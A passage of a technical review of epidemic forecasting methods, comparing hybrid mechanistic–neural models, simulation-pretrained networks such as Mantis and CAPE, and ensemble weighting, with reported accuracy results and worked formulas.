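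Ruan and colleagues removed parts of STOEP to see what each contributed. Combining information across places lowered the error by 5.6% in Japan and 7.3% in Zhejiang. Adjusting the travel links to recent case curves lowered it by 8.3% in Zhejiang, while removing the damping of β raised it by 1.4%. None of these tests removed the mobility data. Comparing STOEP with GraphWaveNet, the network on which its own is based, gives a rough measure of what the equations add. GraphWaveNet forecast Zhejiang's influenza without equations and had an overall error of 79, compared with 64 for STOEP.

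Zhejiang's provincial disease control agency uses a system based on STOEP for daily influenza forecasts in the 11 cities. Ruan and colleagues report no accuracy figures from that use. They compared STOEP with 22 models but not with a forecast of no change, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy over three days comes from case counts changing slowly.

Other hybrids use the equations less directly to make forecasts. *Epidemiology-informed Graph Neural Network for Heterogeneity-aware Epidemic Forecasting* (Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes HeatGNN, a network trained with a PINN-style penalty to learn which places have similar transmission. An ordinary neural layer then makes the forecast, so the SIR equations do not limit it directly.

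### Correcting a finished forecast

A neural network can also correct a compartmental model's output without changing the model. *DeepGLEAM* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) does this with the worldwide GLEAM simulation. GLEAM forecasts COVID-19 deaths, then the network adds a correction learned from GLEAM's past errors. For example, if GLEAM had usually been 10% too low in similar circumstances, the network might raise a forecast of 500 deaths to about 550.

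Correcting a model's output after its equations have run is convenient because the network does not have to run inside a large simulation during training. But the network learns the errors of one version of one model, and those errors may change when the developers revise the model or a new variant arrives. The equations also no longer constrain the corrected result.

Wu and colleagues report that the correction improved GLEAM's forecasts, but in the COVID-19 forecast hub, DeepGLEAM's overall score was slightly worse than the GLEAM-based model's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2021) compared several ways of adding uncertainty ranges to DeepGLEAM's state forecasts. The results were similar whether the network forecast the four weeks one after another or all together.

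### Drawing on past influenza seasons

In *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) added data from past seasons to an SIR model without using a neural network. They started with a particle filter, which runs many copies of the model and gives more weight to those that match each week's count. A standard filter stops choosing between copies after the last observation, so some go on to produce epidemics unlike any in the historical record.

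Andronico and colleagues kept the selection going into the future with a second filter. For each week of the forecast, their better version gives every copy a weight that depends on its predicted incidence z:

$$w=\text{Normal}(z;\ \text{mean }m,\ \text{standard deviation }\alpha s)$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of incidence in that calendar week over past seasons, and α controls how closely the forecast must follow past seasons. Suppose the mean is 40 cases per 10,000 people, the standard deviation is 15, and α is 1. A copy that predicts 70 cases is two standard deviations above the mean and gets about 14% of the weight of a copy that predicts 40. The filter then draws a new set of copies according to these weights and moves on to the next week.

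The tests used French data on influenza-like illness from 1985 to 2019, excluding the 2009–10 pandemic season, with 25 seasons for training and 8 for testing. The second filter gave the best average score for all six targets, which were incidence one to four weeks ahead and the timing and height of the peak. Its WIS was about a quarter of the standard filter's for peak timing and half for peak height. The improvement was greatest early in the season, when the standard filter kept predicting a peak that was too early and too low.

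The model also beat a seasonal autoregressive model and the average of past seasons, so the SIR equations and the current season's data improved on forecasts based only on the usual winter pattern. Some of the forecasts began in October, so the peak was often predicted well over four weeks ahead. For seasonal influenza, these results are better evidence than any of the tests with mobility data that combining the two approaches improves long-range forecasts.

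Three or four past seasons of training data were enough for the method to beat the standard filter at forecasting two or more weeks ahead and at predicting the peak. But Andronico and colleagues used final, corrected data, and some training seasons came after the test seasons. They also warn against using the method in a pandemic, when pulling the forecast towards ordinary winters would make it worse. Ben-Nun and colleagues found a similar limit when they borrowed values from past seasons.

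### Four countries where hybrids did not help

Satwani and Mishra (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, compared five ways of forecasting daily COVID-19 cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan. They trained the models on data up to 29 July 2022 and tested them on the next 223 days.

The SEIR model's β can change every two weeks during training but stays at its last value throughout the test. One hybrid predicts β from earlier case counts and reproduction numbers, then runs the SEIR equations. The other uses similar inputs to predict the SEIR model's error and adds that prediction to the model's forecast, much as DeepGLEAM does. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, forecasts cases without the SEIR equations. The last method, persistence, repeats the previous day's value. The table gives root-mean-square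 errors in daily cases.

| Model | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR | 5,699 | 32,581 | 19,065 | 90,191 |
| Hybrid, learned β | 5,699 | 32,670 | 19,067 | 90,027 |
| Hybrid, learned correction | 4,958 | 31,252 | 18,532 | 89,435 |
| Random forest | 6,142 | 34,355 | 8,480 | 98,502 |
| Persistence | 430 | 3,328 | 1,733 | 4,753 |

Persistence was by far the most accurate method everywhere. Learning β made almost no difference to the SEIR model. Learning a correction reduced the error by 1% to 13%, but in India it increased the average absolute error by 40%.

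#### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison with persistence is unfair to the SEIR model, which had to forecast up to 223 days ahead from a single starting date, while persistence was given the true value every day and forecast only one day ahead. Satwani and Mishra also smoothed the data with a seven-day average centred on each day. Yesterday's smoothed value therefore includes the counts for today and the next two days, so nobody could have made the persistence forecast in real time. Yesterday's smoothed value also shares six of its seven days with the value to be forecast.

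The study does not include a fair baseline, which would have carried the value for 29 July forward for all 223 days, so it is unclear from its results whether the SEIR model or the hybrids beat a simple forecast at the same range. The random forest did worse than the SEIR model in three of the four countries, even though its task was easier because its case counts were only one to four weeks old.

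A long test window is reasonable, since people expect compartmental models to be accurate at long range. But averaging over 223 days mixes forecasts one week ahead with forecasts seven months ahead. The study also forecasts from only one starting date per country, so the daily errors are strongly correlated and its very small p-values overstate the evidence. Forecasts from many dates, scored separately at each horizon, would have been more informative.

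#### What the hybrids had to work with

It is more useful to compare the SEIR model with the two hybrids, which had the same training period and at least as much information. Even so, the hybrids gained little or nothing from machine learning, which counts against the idea that adding a learned component reliably improves a compartmental model.

However, the underlying model suited 2022 poorly. It assumes permanent immunity, but people were catching COVID-19 repeatedly by then, and a fixed β cannot represent a new variant. In India, the SEIR model's average percentage error was 100%, which means it predicted almost no cases for the whole period. It had estimated that India reported only 4% of infections, so it may have counted most of the population as permanently immune. A network that only adjusts β cannot correct this, because β has little effect once almost nobody is susceptible.

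The hybrids also had no mobility, vaccination or weather data, so the study tests whether machine learning can get more out of past case counts and gives little evidence about the value of detailed data.

Satwani and Mishra fitted β only to the training period. They write that fitting it to the whole period, including the test days, would have produced much better scores. Fitting to the test days is an error worth checking for in any hybrid study, because a flexible β then already reflects the data the model is supposed to predict.

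### How the tests compare

How far a test's results would carry over to real forecasting depends partly on whether the test included a simple baseline, whether it used data as first reported, and how it handled future covariates.

| Test | Simple baseline | Data as first reported | Future covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, spring 2020 | None | Yes, except when removing components | Forecast from their own past |
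| California | Last value carried forward | Yes for mobility, not stated for cases | Not needed, as the date is the only input |
| STOEP | None | Not stated | Travel forecast from past travel |
| French influenza | Average of past seasons | No | None used |
| Four countries | Previous day's value, updated daily | No | None used |

Unlike the Chicago study by Chang and colleagues, these tests did not give models the real future values of their covariates for the main forecasts. The missing baselines are a bigger problem, because most models in the COVID-19 hub failed to beat a flat line when forecasting state cases. Beating other models therefore does not establish that a forecast is useful. Revised data can also distort small differences, and the gains of 1% to 8% from individual parts of STOEP are no larger than the distortion that McDonald and colleagues measured.

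The live tests of Google's model and DeepGLEAM avoided the problem of revised data, but neither forecast more than four weeks ahead. The French and four-country studies forecast further ahead but used no outside covariates. So none of these studies tested whether mobility or similar data can improve a hybrid model's forecasts beyond four weeks.

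## Training a general forecaster on simulated epidemics

The hybrids discussed so far build transmission equations into the model, usually as a training penalty or as a core that turns learned rates into case counts. Another approach uses the equations to generate training data. A modeller simulates a huge number of outbreaks, trains a neural network to forecast them, and then gives the network real counts from a disease and place it was not trained on. Mantis, the best-known example, was about as accurate as the leading models of the COVID-19 hub in a retrospective test. It also forecasts eight weeks ahead. It is less clear whether its accuracy comes from the transmission mechanisms in its simulations or from the amount of training data.

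### From one set of equations to a range of them

For each simulation, the simulator randomly selects which compartments to include, how fast the disease spreads, how long immunity lasts, and whether a government intervenes. It then runs the resulting equations and turns the true infections into the late and incomplete counts that a health agency would see. The network receives the first part of these counts and predicts the rest.

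SIR-INN was also trained on simulated curves, but they all came from a single SIR model, and each real outbreak still required a search for the R0 that matched it. The networks in this section forecast directly from past counts, without estimating β or R0 for each outbreak.

Mantis learns to forecast quantiles by minimising the quantile loss. For an outcome y and a forecast ŷ of quantile q, this is:

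$$\rho_q=\max\big(q(y-\hat y),\ (q-1)(y-\hat y)\big)$$

For the 90% quantile, an outcome ten cases above the forecast costs 9 and an outcome ten cases below it costs 1. The average loss is lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast one time in ten. (The WIS is twice the average of this loss over all the quantiles, so such a network trains on essentially the score that hubs use.)

Suppose 1,000 of the simulated outbreaks have a recent history almost identical to Ohio's, and 900 of them have fewer than 300 admissions four weeks later. The best forecast of the 90% quantile is then about 300. The network doesn't look up similar outbreaks one by one, but training pushes it towards the same answer. In Bayesian terms, it approximates:

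$$p(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=\sum_M\int p(\text{future}\mid\text{past},\theta,M)\;p(\theta,M\mid\text{past})\,d\theta$$

Here M is the structure of the compartmental model and θ is its rates. An ordinary SEIR forecast fixes M in advance, whereas the neural network's forecast averages over every structure and set of rates in the simulations, giving more weight to those that fit the counts so far. A particle filter does something similar for a single M, but it has to run thousands of simulations for each new outbreak, while the network needs simulations only for training.

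The drawback is that no equation constrains the forecast. The network outputs case numbers without tracking people moving between compartments, so its predicted infections don't have to fall when susceptible people run short, or even stay below the size of the population. Its forecasts are usually plausible because the simulated outbreaks it was trained on were, but they may not be for an outbreak unlike any of those.

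### How the outbreaks are simulated

Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Mantis*, trained their network on more than 400 million simulated days, or over a million years of daily counts. They used no real data. The simulator has since grown into a public package, which Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, describe along with a dataset of 500,000 outbreaks covering a billion days. Reservoir produces an outbreak in these steps:

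1. It draws a structure. One run may be an SIR model, the next an SEIR model with waning immunity, and another a disease that leaves no immunity at all. Infection can pass directly between people, through insects such as mosquitoes, or through a contaminated environment.
2. It draws the rates and divides the population into places and age groups. Transmission can vary with the seasons and can jump to a new level up to four times.
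3. It decides whether there are interventions, such as isolation or school closures. These either follow a schedule or begin some days after infections cross a threshold and end when infections fall below a lower one, so restrictions can come and go several times.
4. It simulates infections and recoveries as random events.
5. It adds under-reporting, delays and day-to-day noise, and produces reported cases, hospital admissions and occupancy, deaths, virus levels in wastewater, and visits to doctors.

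These choices determine what patterns the network learns. In the respiratory simulations for the 2025 version of Mantis, the transmission rate, β, jumped an average of twice in 2,000 days, so only about 6% of eight-week periods contained a jump. Seasons and interventions also changed the rate. A forecaster who runs an SEIR model has to supply future values of β, whereas Mantis's forecasts reflect how often β changed in its simulations. If transmission changes more often in a real pandemic than in the simulations, the forecast ranges will be too narrow.

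The simulator also discards outbreaks that die out almost at once, by default those with fewer than five infections for an endemic disease or fewer than ten otherwise. Dudley and colleagues point out that this removes many runs with an R0 close to 1. A network trained on the remaining runs may therefore overpredict growth from the first few cases.

A more serious omission is that people in Reservoir don't voluntarily become more cautious when infections rise. Voluntary caution is a likely reason the Austin forecasts ran too high during surges. Interventions triggered by case numbers imitate part of this effect, but not the gradual changes people make without an official order. Reservoir also leaves out hospital bed shortages, and its contact patterns are artificial rather than taken from surveys in particular countries.

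### Mantis and the COVID-19 hub

Mantis takes up to 112 weeks of past counts, along with the population, the calendar date and the broad type of transmission. One version also takes a second series, such as hospital admissions when the target is deaths. Filters of four widths pick out short and long patterns in the series. Sixteen more layers compare each point with its neighbours and with the rest of the history, and the network matches the result against 256 learned epidemic patterns. It then forecasts one step at a time, as 23 quantiles. Mantis has about 150 million parameters, but training took about two days on a single graphics processor.

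Dudley and colleagues tested it on weekly COVID-19 deaths in the US states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico from April 2020 to November 2021. They compared its forecasts with those that teams had sent to the hub at the time. The table gives scores relative to the flat baseline.

| Model | Absolute error | WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
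| UMass-MechBayes (compartmental) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| DeepGLEAM (hybrid) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 91% |
| Seasonal autoregression | 1.08 | 1.10 | 81% |
| Recurrent network | 1.37 | 1.54 | 70% |

The first three models are practically tied, which is impressive for a network trained without real data, since the hub teams refitted their models every week and could correct odd forecasts by hand. One of the three is a compartmental model fitted to COVID-19 in the usual way, so the test suggests that Mantis can save a health department the work of building and maintaining such a model. It doesn't show that training on a broad range of simulated diseases gives better forecasts than using one well-chosen set of equations.

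The comparison was retrospective, but Dudley and colleagues tried to give Mantis only the data available on each forecast date. They still had hindsight when they built the simulator, after the pandemic. It includes repeated waves, restrictions triggered by case counts and testing that expands over time, and they cite COVID-19 studies for the ranges of the latent period and of waning immunity. A team building a simulator in April 2020 might well have left out some of these features. This objection applies less to the tests on older diseases.

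Mantis is now used in real time. It joined a local forecasting hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 season, and by August 2026 public health agencies in several countries were using it, according to Dudley and colleagues. They also report that it has achieved high accuracy on 16 diseases, up from six in the 2025 paper. They give no scores from the agencies' use.

### Other diseases and longer horizons

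The 2025 paper compares Mantis with 48 models, but most of those from other groups were in the COVID-19 test. For the other diseases, Dudley and colleagues compared Mantis with three models they set up themselves: exponential smoothing, a seasonal autoregression and a recurrent network. The total of 48 appears to count these three again for each dataset. The table gives the WIS relative to the flat baseline, which is set at 1.

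| Data | Mantis | Best of the three rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza admissions, Michigan regions | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Influenza-like illness, US states | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Dengue, one Brazilian state | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Smallpox, US states, 1925–33 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Scarlet fever, US states, 1910–50 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Hepatitis B, US states, 1978–88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Mantis beat the flat line by 12% to 20%, while most of its rivals did not beat it. The influenza-like-illness test left out FluSight's leading models, which would have made it more demanding. For the historical diseases, Dudley and colleagues dropped every series with at least a tenth of its values missing. This excluded most states, so the results give little evidence about records with many gaps.

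All of these tests except the Michigan one used an eight-week horizon, making them some of the few results for unconditional forecasts beyond four weeks. For COVID-19 deaths, Mantis had a lower relative error at eight weeks than any hub model had at four. This comparison overstates Mantis's advantage, because the flat baseline used to calculate relative error also gets worse at longer horizons. It is more persuasive that Mantis's eight-week error, measured in number of deaths, was below the median hub model's four-week error. But the paper gives no eight-week scores for the hub models, so a good compartmental model might have done as well.

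Good average scores can also hide large timing errors. In the Brazilian state of Alagoas, Mantis predicted the 2004 dengue surge at about the right height but 18 weeks too early. The forecast was plausible, but mosquito-control teams relying on it would have gone out in the wrong season.

Dudley and colleagues report that adding hospital admissions improved forecasts of COVID-19 deaths at two, four, six and eight weeks, with larger gains at the longer horizons. The earlier hybrid studies provided weaker evidence that a second data series can help beyond four weeks. However, admissions are more closely tied to deaths than mobility or weather is, and Mantis can learn to use a covariate only if the simulator produces it. Reservoir now outputs wastewater data but not phone mobility. Adding mobility would mean specifying how it relates to infections, which an ordinary compartmental model also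 requires.

#### Outbreaks unlike the simulations

A network trained only on simulations reproduces their mistakes. If the simulator overstates the effect of restrictions, the network's forecasts will too. A forecaster using a fitted SEIR model can see an implausible recovery rate and change it, whereas correcting an assumption in Mantis requires simulating new outbreaks and training the network again. That takes only two days of computing, but the forecaster first has to notice the error, and the network outputs no rates that might reveal it.

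Dudley and colleagues reply that Mantis also works outside its training range. The longest average infectious period in its simulations is ten days, while hepatitis B can last for years, yet Mantis tied for the best WIS on that disease. They concede that this test is easy, because hepatitis B counts mostly fluctuate around a steady level. The result for influenza-like illness is more convincing, because Mantis had never trained on percentages of clinic visits, and these rise and fall in large waves.

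Mantis also doesn't take planned restrictions or vaccination campaigns as input, so it can't produce projections, such as the effect of closing schools in November. A health agency that wants such projections still needs a model with explicit equations.

### CAPE: learning the hidden compartments

Mantis trains only on series that an agency could observe. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes CAPE, which also uses the true number of people in every compartment. Only a simulation can supply those counts.

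CAPE's simulator assembles random models from a catalogue of 12 compartments and more than 20 kinds of flow between them. It rejects any that lose people or have no route from susceptible to infectious. For each compartment, CAPE learns a list of numbers called a prototype, which it combines with the recent history of infections to predict that compartment's next values. During training, it learns to predict all the compartments in the simulated model and the current reproduction number from the infection curve alone.

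For a real disease, nobody knows which compartments apply. CAPE therefore makes many forecasts. In each one, it keeps the basic compartments and switches off each of the others with a probability of one half. The average is the final forecast, and the spread indicates the uncertainty. This imitates an ensemble of compartmental models, but the compartments are network outputs, and no equation ensures that people who enter one compartment leave another.

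Liu and colleagues tested CAPE on historical American records of 17 diseases. Trained only on simulations, it had a mean squared error of 0.161, and a second round of training on real diseases lowered this to 0.154. The error was 0.235 for an autoregressive model (ARIMA) and 0.427 for a fitted SIR model. The SIR model did worse than the simulation-trained CAPE on every disease except influenza, which supports the idea that many sets of equations are more useful than a single simple one.

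CAPE's lead over ARIMA is less secure because it depends largely on influenza, where ARIMA's error was 1.725, several times its error on any other disease. Across the other 16 diseases, the average error was 0.142 for ARIMA, 0.143 for CAPE trained on simulations and 0.137 for CAPE with real data added. On average, then, a network trained on millions of simulated epidemics was about as accurate on these diseases as a statistical method in use for half a century. On influenza, three of the other neural networks had lower errors than both versions of CAPE.

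CAPE has at most a few million parameters, and Liu and colleagues find that larger versions do better. Their fitted curve implies that ten times as many parameters would cut the error by about 18%.

### GENIE: learning from a detailed simulation

A third design produces forecasts for small areas. Agent-based models simulate individual people and can represent local detail that compartmental models average away, but fitting one to an outbreak takes so many slow runs that the forecast may arrive too late. *GENIE* (Guzmán-Rincón, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent-based model in advance and trains a network on the results, which can then forecast almost in real time.

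One part of GENIE learns how the disease behaves everywhere, and the other learns what is particular to each place, for example that infections usually arrive there late. The Google model similarly combines shared weights with local adjustments. GENIE produces a set of possible future epidemics instead of a single curve, which makes it easy to calculate the chance that admissions in an area will exceed its beds.

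Guzmán-Rincón and colleagues report that GENIE outperformed established statistical and machine-learning models on several measures, including the timing and height of the peak in hospital admissions. Long-range forecasts have most often failed on peak timing, so this result is worth testing in a live forecasting hub. GENIE depends on one detailed simulator, whereas Mantis and CAPE draw on many simple ones. Relying on one simulator should help where it describes the region and the disease well, but it leaves GENIE more exposed to the simulator's errors where it does not.

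### Mechanism or amount of data

The improvement could come from training the network on examples of how epidemics behave, or from training it on far more data than any surveillance system could provide.

Dudley and colleagues also trained the Mantis network on real COVID-19 deaths alone, retraining it as the pandemic went on. This raised its error by 262%, which would put it at about 2.4 times the flat baseline's. They conclude that training on mechanistic simulations is essential, but a network with 150 million parameters was bound to fail with only a few months of weekly counts, so the test mainly confirms that it needs a lot of data of some kind. A recurrent network with about a two-hundredth of the parameters, trained on the same simulations as Mantis, had an 89% higher error than Mantis. That would also make it less accurate than the flat baseline, so the simulations alone are not sufficient.

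A study using real training data suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining doesn't depend on epidemic data. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) trained a network called PatchTST first on one of four other datasets and then on influenza-like illness data, to forecast illness in ten American regions one to four weeks ahead. The table gives the network's mean squared error.

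| First trained on | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.419 |
| Road traffic in California | 0.131 | 0.684 | 0.422 |
| 100,000 series from many fields | 0.130 | 0.677 | 0.415 |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |

Prior training made little difference one week ahead but reduced the error by 5% to 6% at four weeks. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that training on influenza admissions, the most closely related series, helped most on average. Training on traffic sensor data gave over 60% of that improvement, and at four weeks it helped as much as training on COVID-19 deaths.

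Results from a second network, iTransformer, support their reading more strongly. Training on influenza admissions reduced its average error by 10% and training on traffic by only 1%, while training on COVID-19 deaths increased it by 4%. The admissions data may also have had an unfair advantage. They cover roughly the last three seasons, and a chronological split puts the test weeks at the end of the record, so the network could have trained on some of the winters it later had to forecast.

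The success of general-purpose models supports the same conclusion. Chronos-2, which has no transmission equations, beat a partly mechanistic ensemble in Europe, and Panja and colleagues found that it and TimesFM outperformed 13 other data-driven models. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues also report strong short-term accuracy from such models on diseases including influenza and dengue. However, CAPE had a lower error than Chronos-2 on the historical American data, and Dudley and colleagues left the original Chronos out of their results because it performed too poorly.

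CAPE's experiments come closest to separating the two explanations. On six diseases, Liu and colleagues measured an average error of 1.987 with no prior training, 1.070 after training on real epidemics and 1.047 after training on simulated infection curves. Simulated curves therefore worked about as well as real ones. When they also trained the network to predict the hidden compartments, the error fell to 0.400. This is the best evidence that mechanism matters, since real data don't include those compartments. However, the change also added new parts to the network, and some of the gain may come from those parts rather than from the new information.

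They also trained on real data, holding the number of examples constant and varying only the diseases. The error was 0.338 when the training diseases had curves similar to the target's, 0.324 when they had dissimilar curves, and 0.309 with a mixture. Variety therefore helped more than similarity, which favours broad simulators over ones built to resemble a single disease.

A more decisive experiment would train the Mantis network twice on the same number of days of data, once from simulated epidemics and once from artificial waves of similar size and shape that follow no transmission equations. If the first version forecast no better eight weeks ahead, the equations would be mainly a convenient way to generate training curves. None of these studies made that comparison, and Jafari and colleagues forecast only up to four weeks ahead, before the depletion of susceptible people would usually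 matter most.

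## Combining separate models in an ensemble

An ensemble combines compartmental and data-driven models without changing either. For example, a compartmental model and an autoregression each forecast next week's hospital admissions, and the ensemble averages the two forecasts. This doesn't require building equations into a neural network or simulating training data, so forecast hubs can combine dozens of models every week. Whether the average beats the best single model depends on how accurate the models are and how often they are wrong in the same direction.

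### When an average beats the better model

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, and their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the ensemble gives the first forecast a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the variance of its error is:

$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the lowest variance:

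$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the two models have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the better model alone has a variance of 1 and the weaker one 2.25. The table gives the ensemble's variance for several correlations, assuming no weight can be negative.

| Correlation | Variance, equal weights | Best weight on the better model | Variance, best weights |
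|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 69% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 77% | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 93% | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 100% | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.3, equal weights do slightly worse than the better model alone. The best weights reduce the variance to 0.87, which lowers the standard deviation by 7%. Equal weights beat the better model only if the correlation is below 0.25.

The best weight on the better model reaches 100% when ρ = σ₁/σ₂, which is 2/3 here. At any higher correlation, the formula gives the weaker model a negative weight, because subtracting part of a forecast that makes the same mistakes on a larger scale cancels some of the shared error. Forecasters rarely use negative weights, since this works only if they know the correlation accurately.

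A less accurate model can improve an ensemble more than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing model. Adding a second model with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.90, while adding the weaker model with a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 0.87. This is the main argument for mixing model families. Compartmental and data-driven models make different assumptions, so their errors may be less correlated than those of two autoregressions. But averaging does not remove a bias that the models share. If every model assumes that a lockdown will continue and it ends, all the forecasts will be too low, including the average.

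### Weights that depend on the horizon

Suppose the common view is right, and the data-driven model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 at short range and the compartmental model's 1.5, with the figures reversed at long range. (All errors grow with the horizon, so the units are larger at long range.) If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.3, the data-driven model should get 77% of the weight at short range and 23% at long range. Keeping the short-range weights at long range would raise the variance from 0.87 to 1.54, compared with 1.04 for equal weights. If the models' strengths do swap in this way, an ensemble needs different weights at different horizons to benefit fully.

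Shifting weight from statistical to compartmental models at longer horizons rests on an assumption that tests on real epidemics do not support as a general rule. In the 2015–16 FluSight season, the best SIR-type model did very well one week ahead and then lost skill faster than the leading statistical model, so weights based on this assumption would have been the wrong way round.

A forecaster could instead estimate the weights from past errors, but data are scarcest at long horizons, where the weights are most needed. A 32-week season provides 32 errors for forecasts one week ahead. Two eight-week-ahead forecasts made a week apart share seven of their eight weeks, so the same season contains only about four separate eight-week periods.

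If the errors are normally distributed, the weaker model in the example would look better over the season about 1% of the time with 32 independent one-week errors and about 22% of the time with four independent errors. The correlation is also hard to estimate from so few errors, and both figures may change when a new variant arrives.

One compromise is to set the weights halfway between the estimated ones and equal ones. In the example, this gives a variance of 0.91 if the estimate is right and 1.25 if it is the wrong way round. Using the estimated weights unchanged gives 0.87 and 1.54. Equal weights give 1.04 in both cases, which helps explain why many ensembles use them.

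### Means, medians and ranges

The mean uses the value of every forecast, so one bad forecast can distort it. If five models predict 90, 100, 105, 110 and 600 admissions, the mean is 201 and the median is 105. The median is clearly better if the 600 comes from a software bug, but it also ignores the 600 if that model is the only one to predict a real surge. When there are no outliers, the median wastes some information. For five models with independent, normally distributed errors, its variance is 43% higher than the mean's. The US COVID-19 hub used the mean in its first few months, then switched to the median.

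A hub can combine whole forecast ranges by averaging either quantiles or probabilities. Suppose one model forecasts about 100 admissions and another about 200, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the quantiles gives a forecast centred on 150, with a 95% interval from 130 to 170, a range to which both models assign very little probability. Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks and gives a 95% interval from about 84 to 216.

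Averaging the models' probabilities widens the forecast when the models disagree, while averaging their quantiles gives a range as wide as the models' ranges are on average. The wider forecast is usually safer if the individual models' ranges are too narrow, as they were in the COVID-19 scenario hub, but it can be too wide if those ranges are already about right.

An ensemble that averages its members' quantiles always scores at least as well on the WIS as its members do on average. This is because the WIS is proportional to the sum of the quantile losses, and each loss is a V-shaped function of the forecast, so the loss of an average forecast can never exceed the average of the losses. Beating the members' average score is therefore very weak evidence of an ensemble's skill. Beating the best member is harder, but nobody knows in advance which member that will be.

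Averaging long-range forecasts can also understate the peak of a wave when the models put it at different times. Suppose two models predict the same bell-shaped wave with a peak of 1,000 weekly admissions, but one puts the peak in week 10 and the other in week 16. If each wave has a standard deviation of two weeks, the average of the two curves peaks at about 506, roughly half the height that both models predict. Hubs can avoid this by asking for the height and date of the peak separately and combining those.

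### A mechanistic model, two statistical methods and all of them together

*Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* (Kandula, Yamana and colleagues, 2018) compares three systems that the team ran live for the 2016–17 season, nationally and in ten US regions. The first was an SEIRS model whose transmission rate depended on humidity, and a filter updated 300 copies of it every week. The second combined two statistical methods that forecast from the most similar past seasons. The third was a "super-ensemble" of six compartmental models and the two statistical methods.

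The super-ensemble weighted its members separately for each target and each week of the season, based on their performance in ten earlier seasons. It was therefore similar to an ensemble whose weights depend on the horizon. The table gives total log scores for the live forecasts, where numbers closer to zero are better. All three systems used the same estimate for one week ahead.

| Target | Mechanistic | Statistical | Super-ensemble |
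|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks ahead | −252 | −288 | −266 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −311 | −322 | −318 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −344 | −340 | −329 |
| Start of season | −134 | −115 | −129 |
| Peak week | −226 | −226 | −231 |
| Peak height | −348 | −311 | −311 |

The mechanistic model had the best scores two and three weeks ahead, while the statistical methods better predicted the start of the season and the height of the peak. This again runs against the common view. However, the mechanistic model was better only in the probabilities it assigned. Its single-number forecasts had a higher average error than those of the statistical methods two, three and four weeks ahead.

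Across all targets, the super-ensemble's live score was only 1% to 2% better than those of the statistical methods and the mechanistic model, and it alone had the best score on one of the six targets in the table. Kandula and colleagues suggest that its forecast ranges were poorly calibrated because they had chosen the weights using single-number forecasts. When they reran the season with the final versions of all three systems, its overall lead grew to 3% over the statistical methods and 8% over the mechanistic model.

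The researchers also adjusted the live forecasts by hand. In some regions the outbreak was so large that the compartmental models ran out of susceptible people, and the researchers had to add more before the forecasts could keep rising. The models had probably started with too few. They are meant to contribute to long-range forecasts by accounting for this depletion, but here it set in too early. Adding susceptible people, together with other corrections, improved the mechanistic model's score for the peak week by 19% but slightly worsened its scores for forecasts two to four weeks ahead.

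#### Adding search data

The CDC's figures for clinic visits were about a week behind, so Kandula and colleagues filled in the missing week with an estimate based mainly on Google searches, along with sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia. Without this estimate, the overall score was 8% worse for the mechanistic model, 3% worse for the statistical methods, and almost the same for the super-ensemble.

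Without the estimate, the mechanistic model's average error rose by 24% one week ahead and by 40% four weeks ahead. An extra week of data probably improves the estimated growth rate, and errors in the growth rate compound over time. The statistical methods' average error rose by only 3% four weeks ahead.

In this test, the compartmental model benefited more from the extra data than the statistical methods did. It needed no new equations, because a separate machine-learning model had already converted the searches into an estimate of clinic visits. This is a simple way for a compartmental model to use detailed data, but it can only improve the estimate of the epidemic's current state.

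### Shared errors in forecast hubs

More recent hub ensembles have usually done well. Hines and colleagues found that the FluSight ensemble ranked among the top performers every year. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* covers 26 European countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble beat both the flat baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds, though its forecast ranges tended to be too narrow. Its lead shrank in some weeks, probably partly because fewer teams participated. In *Winter forecasting of respiratory viruses in Victoria Australia*, Henderson, Moss and colleagues (2026) found that the pilot's two ensembles were often the best models.

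*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that the ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike ensembles in earlier projects, did not consistently beat individual models. Many of the models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe respiratory infections in hospital, some predicted a turning point in late January, but it came in mid-February.

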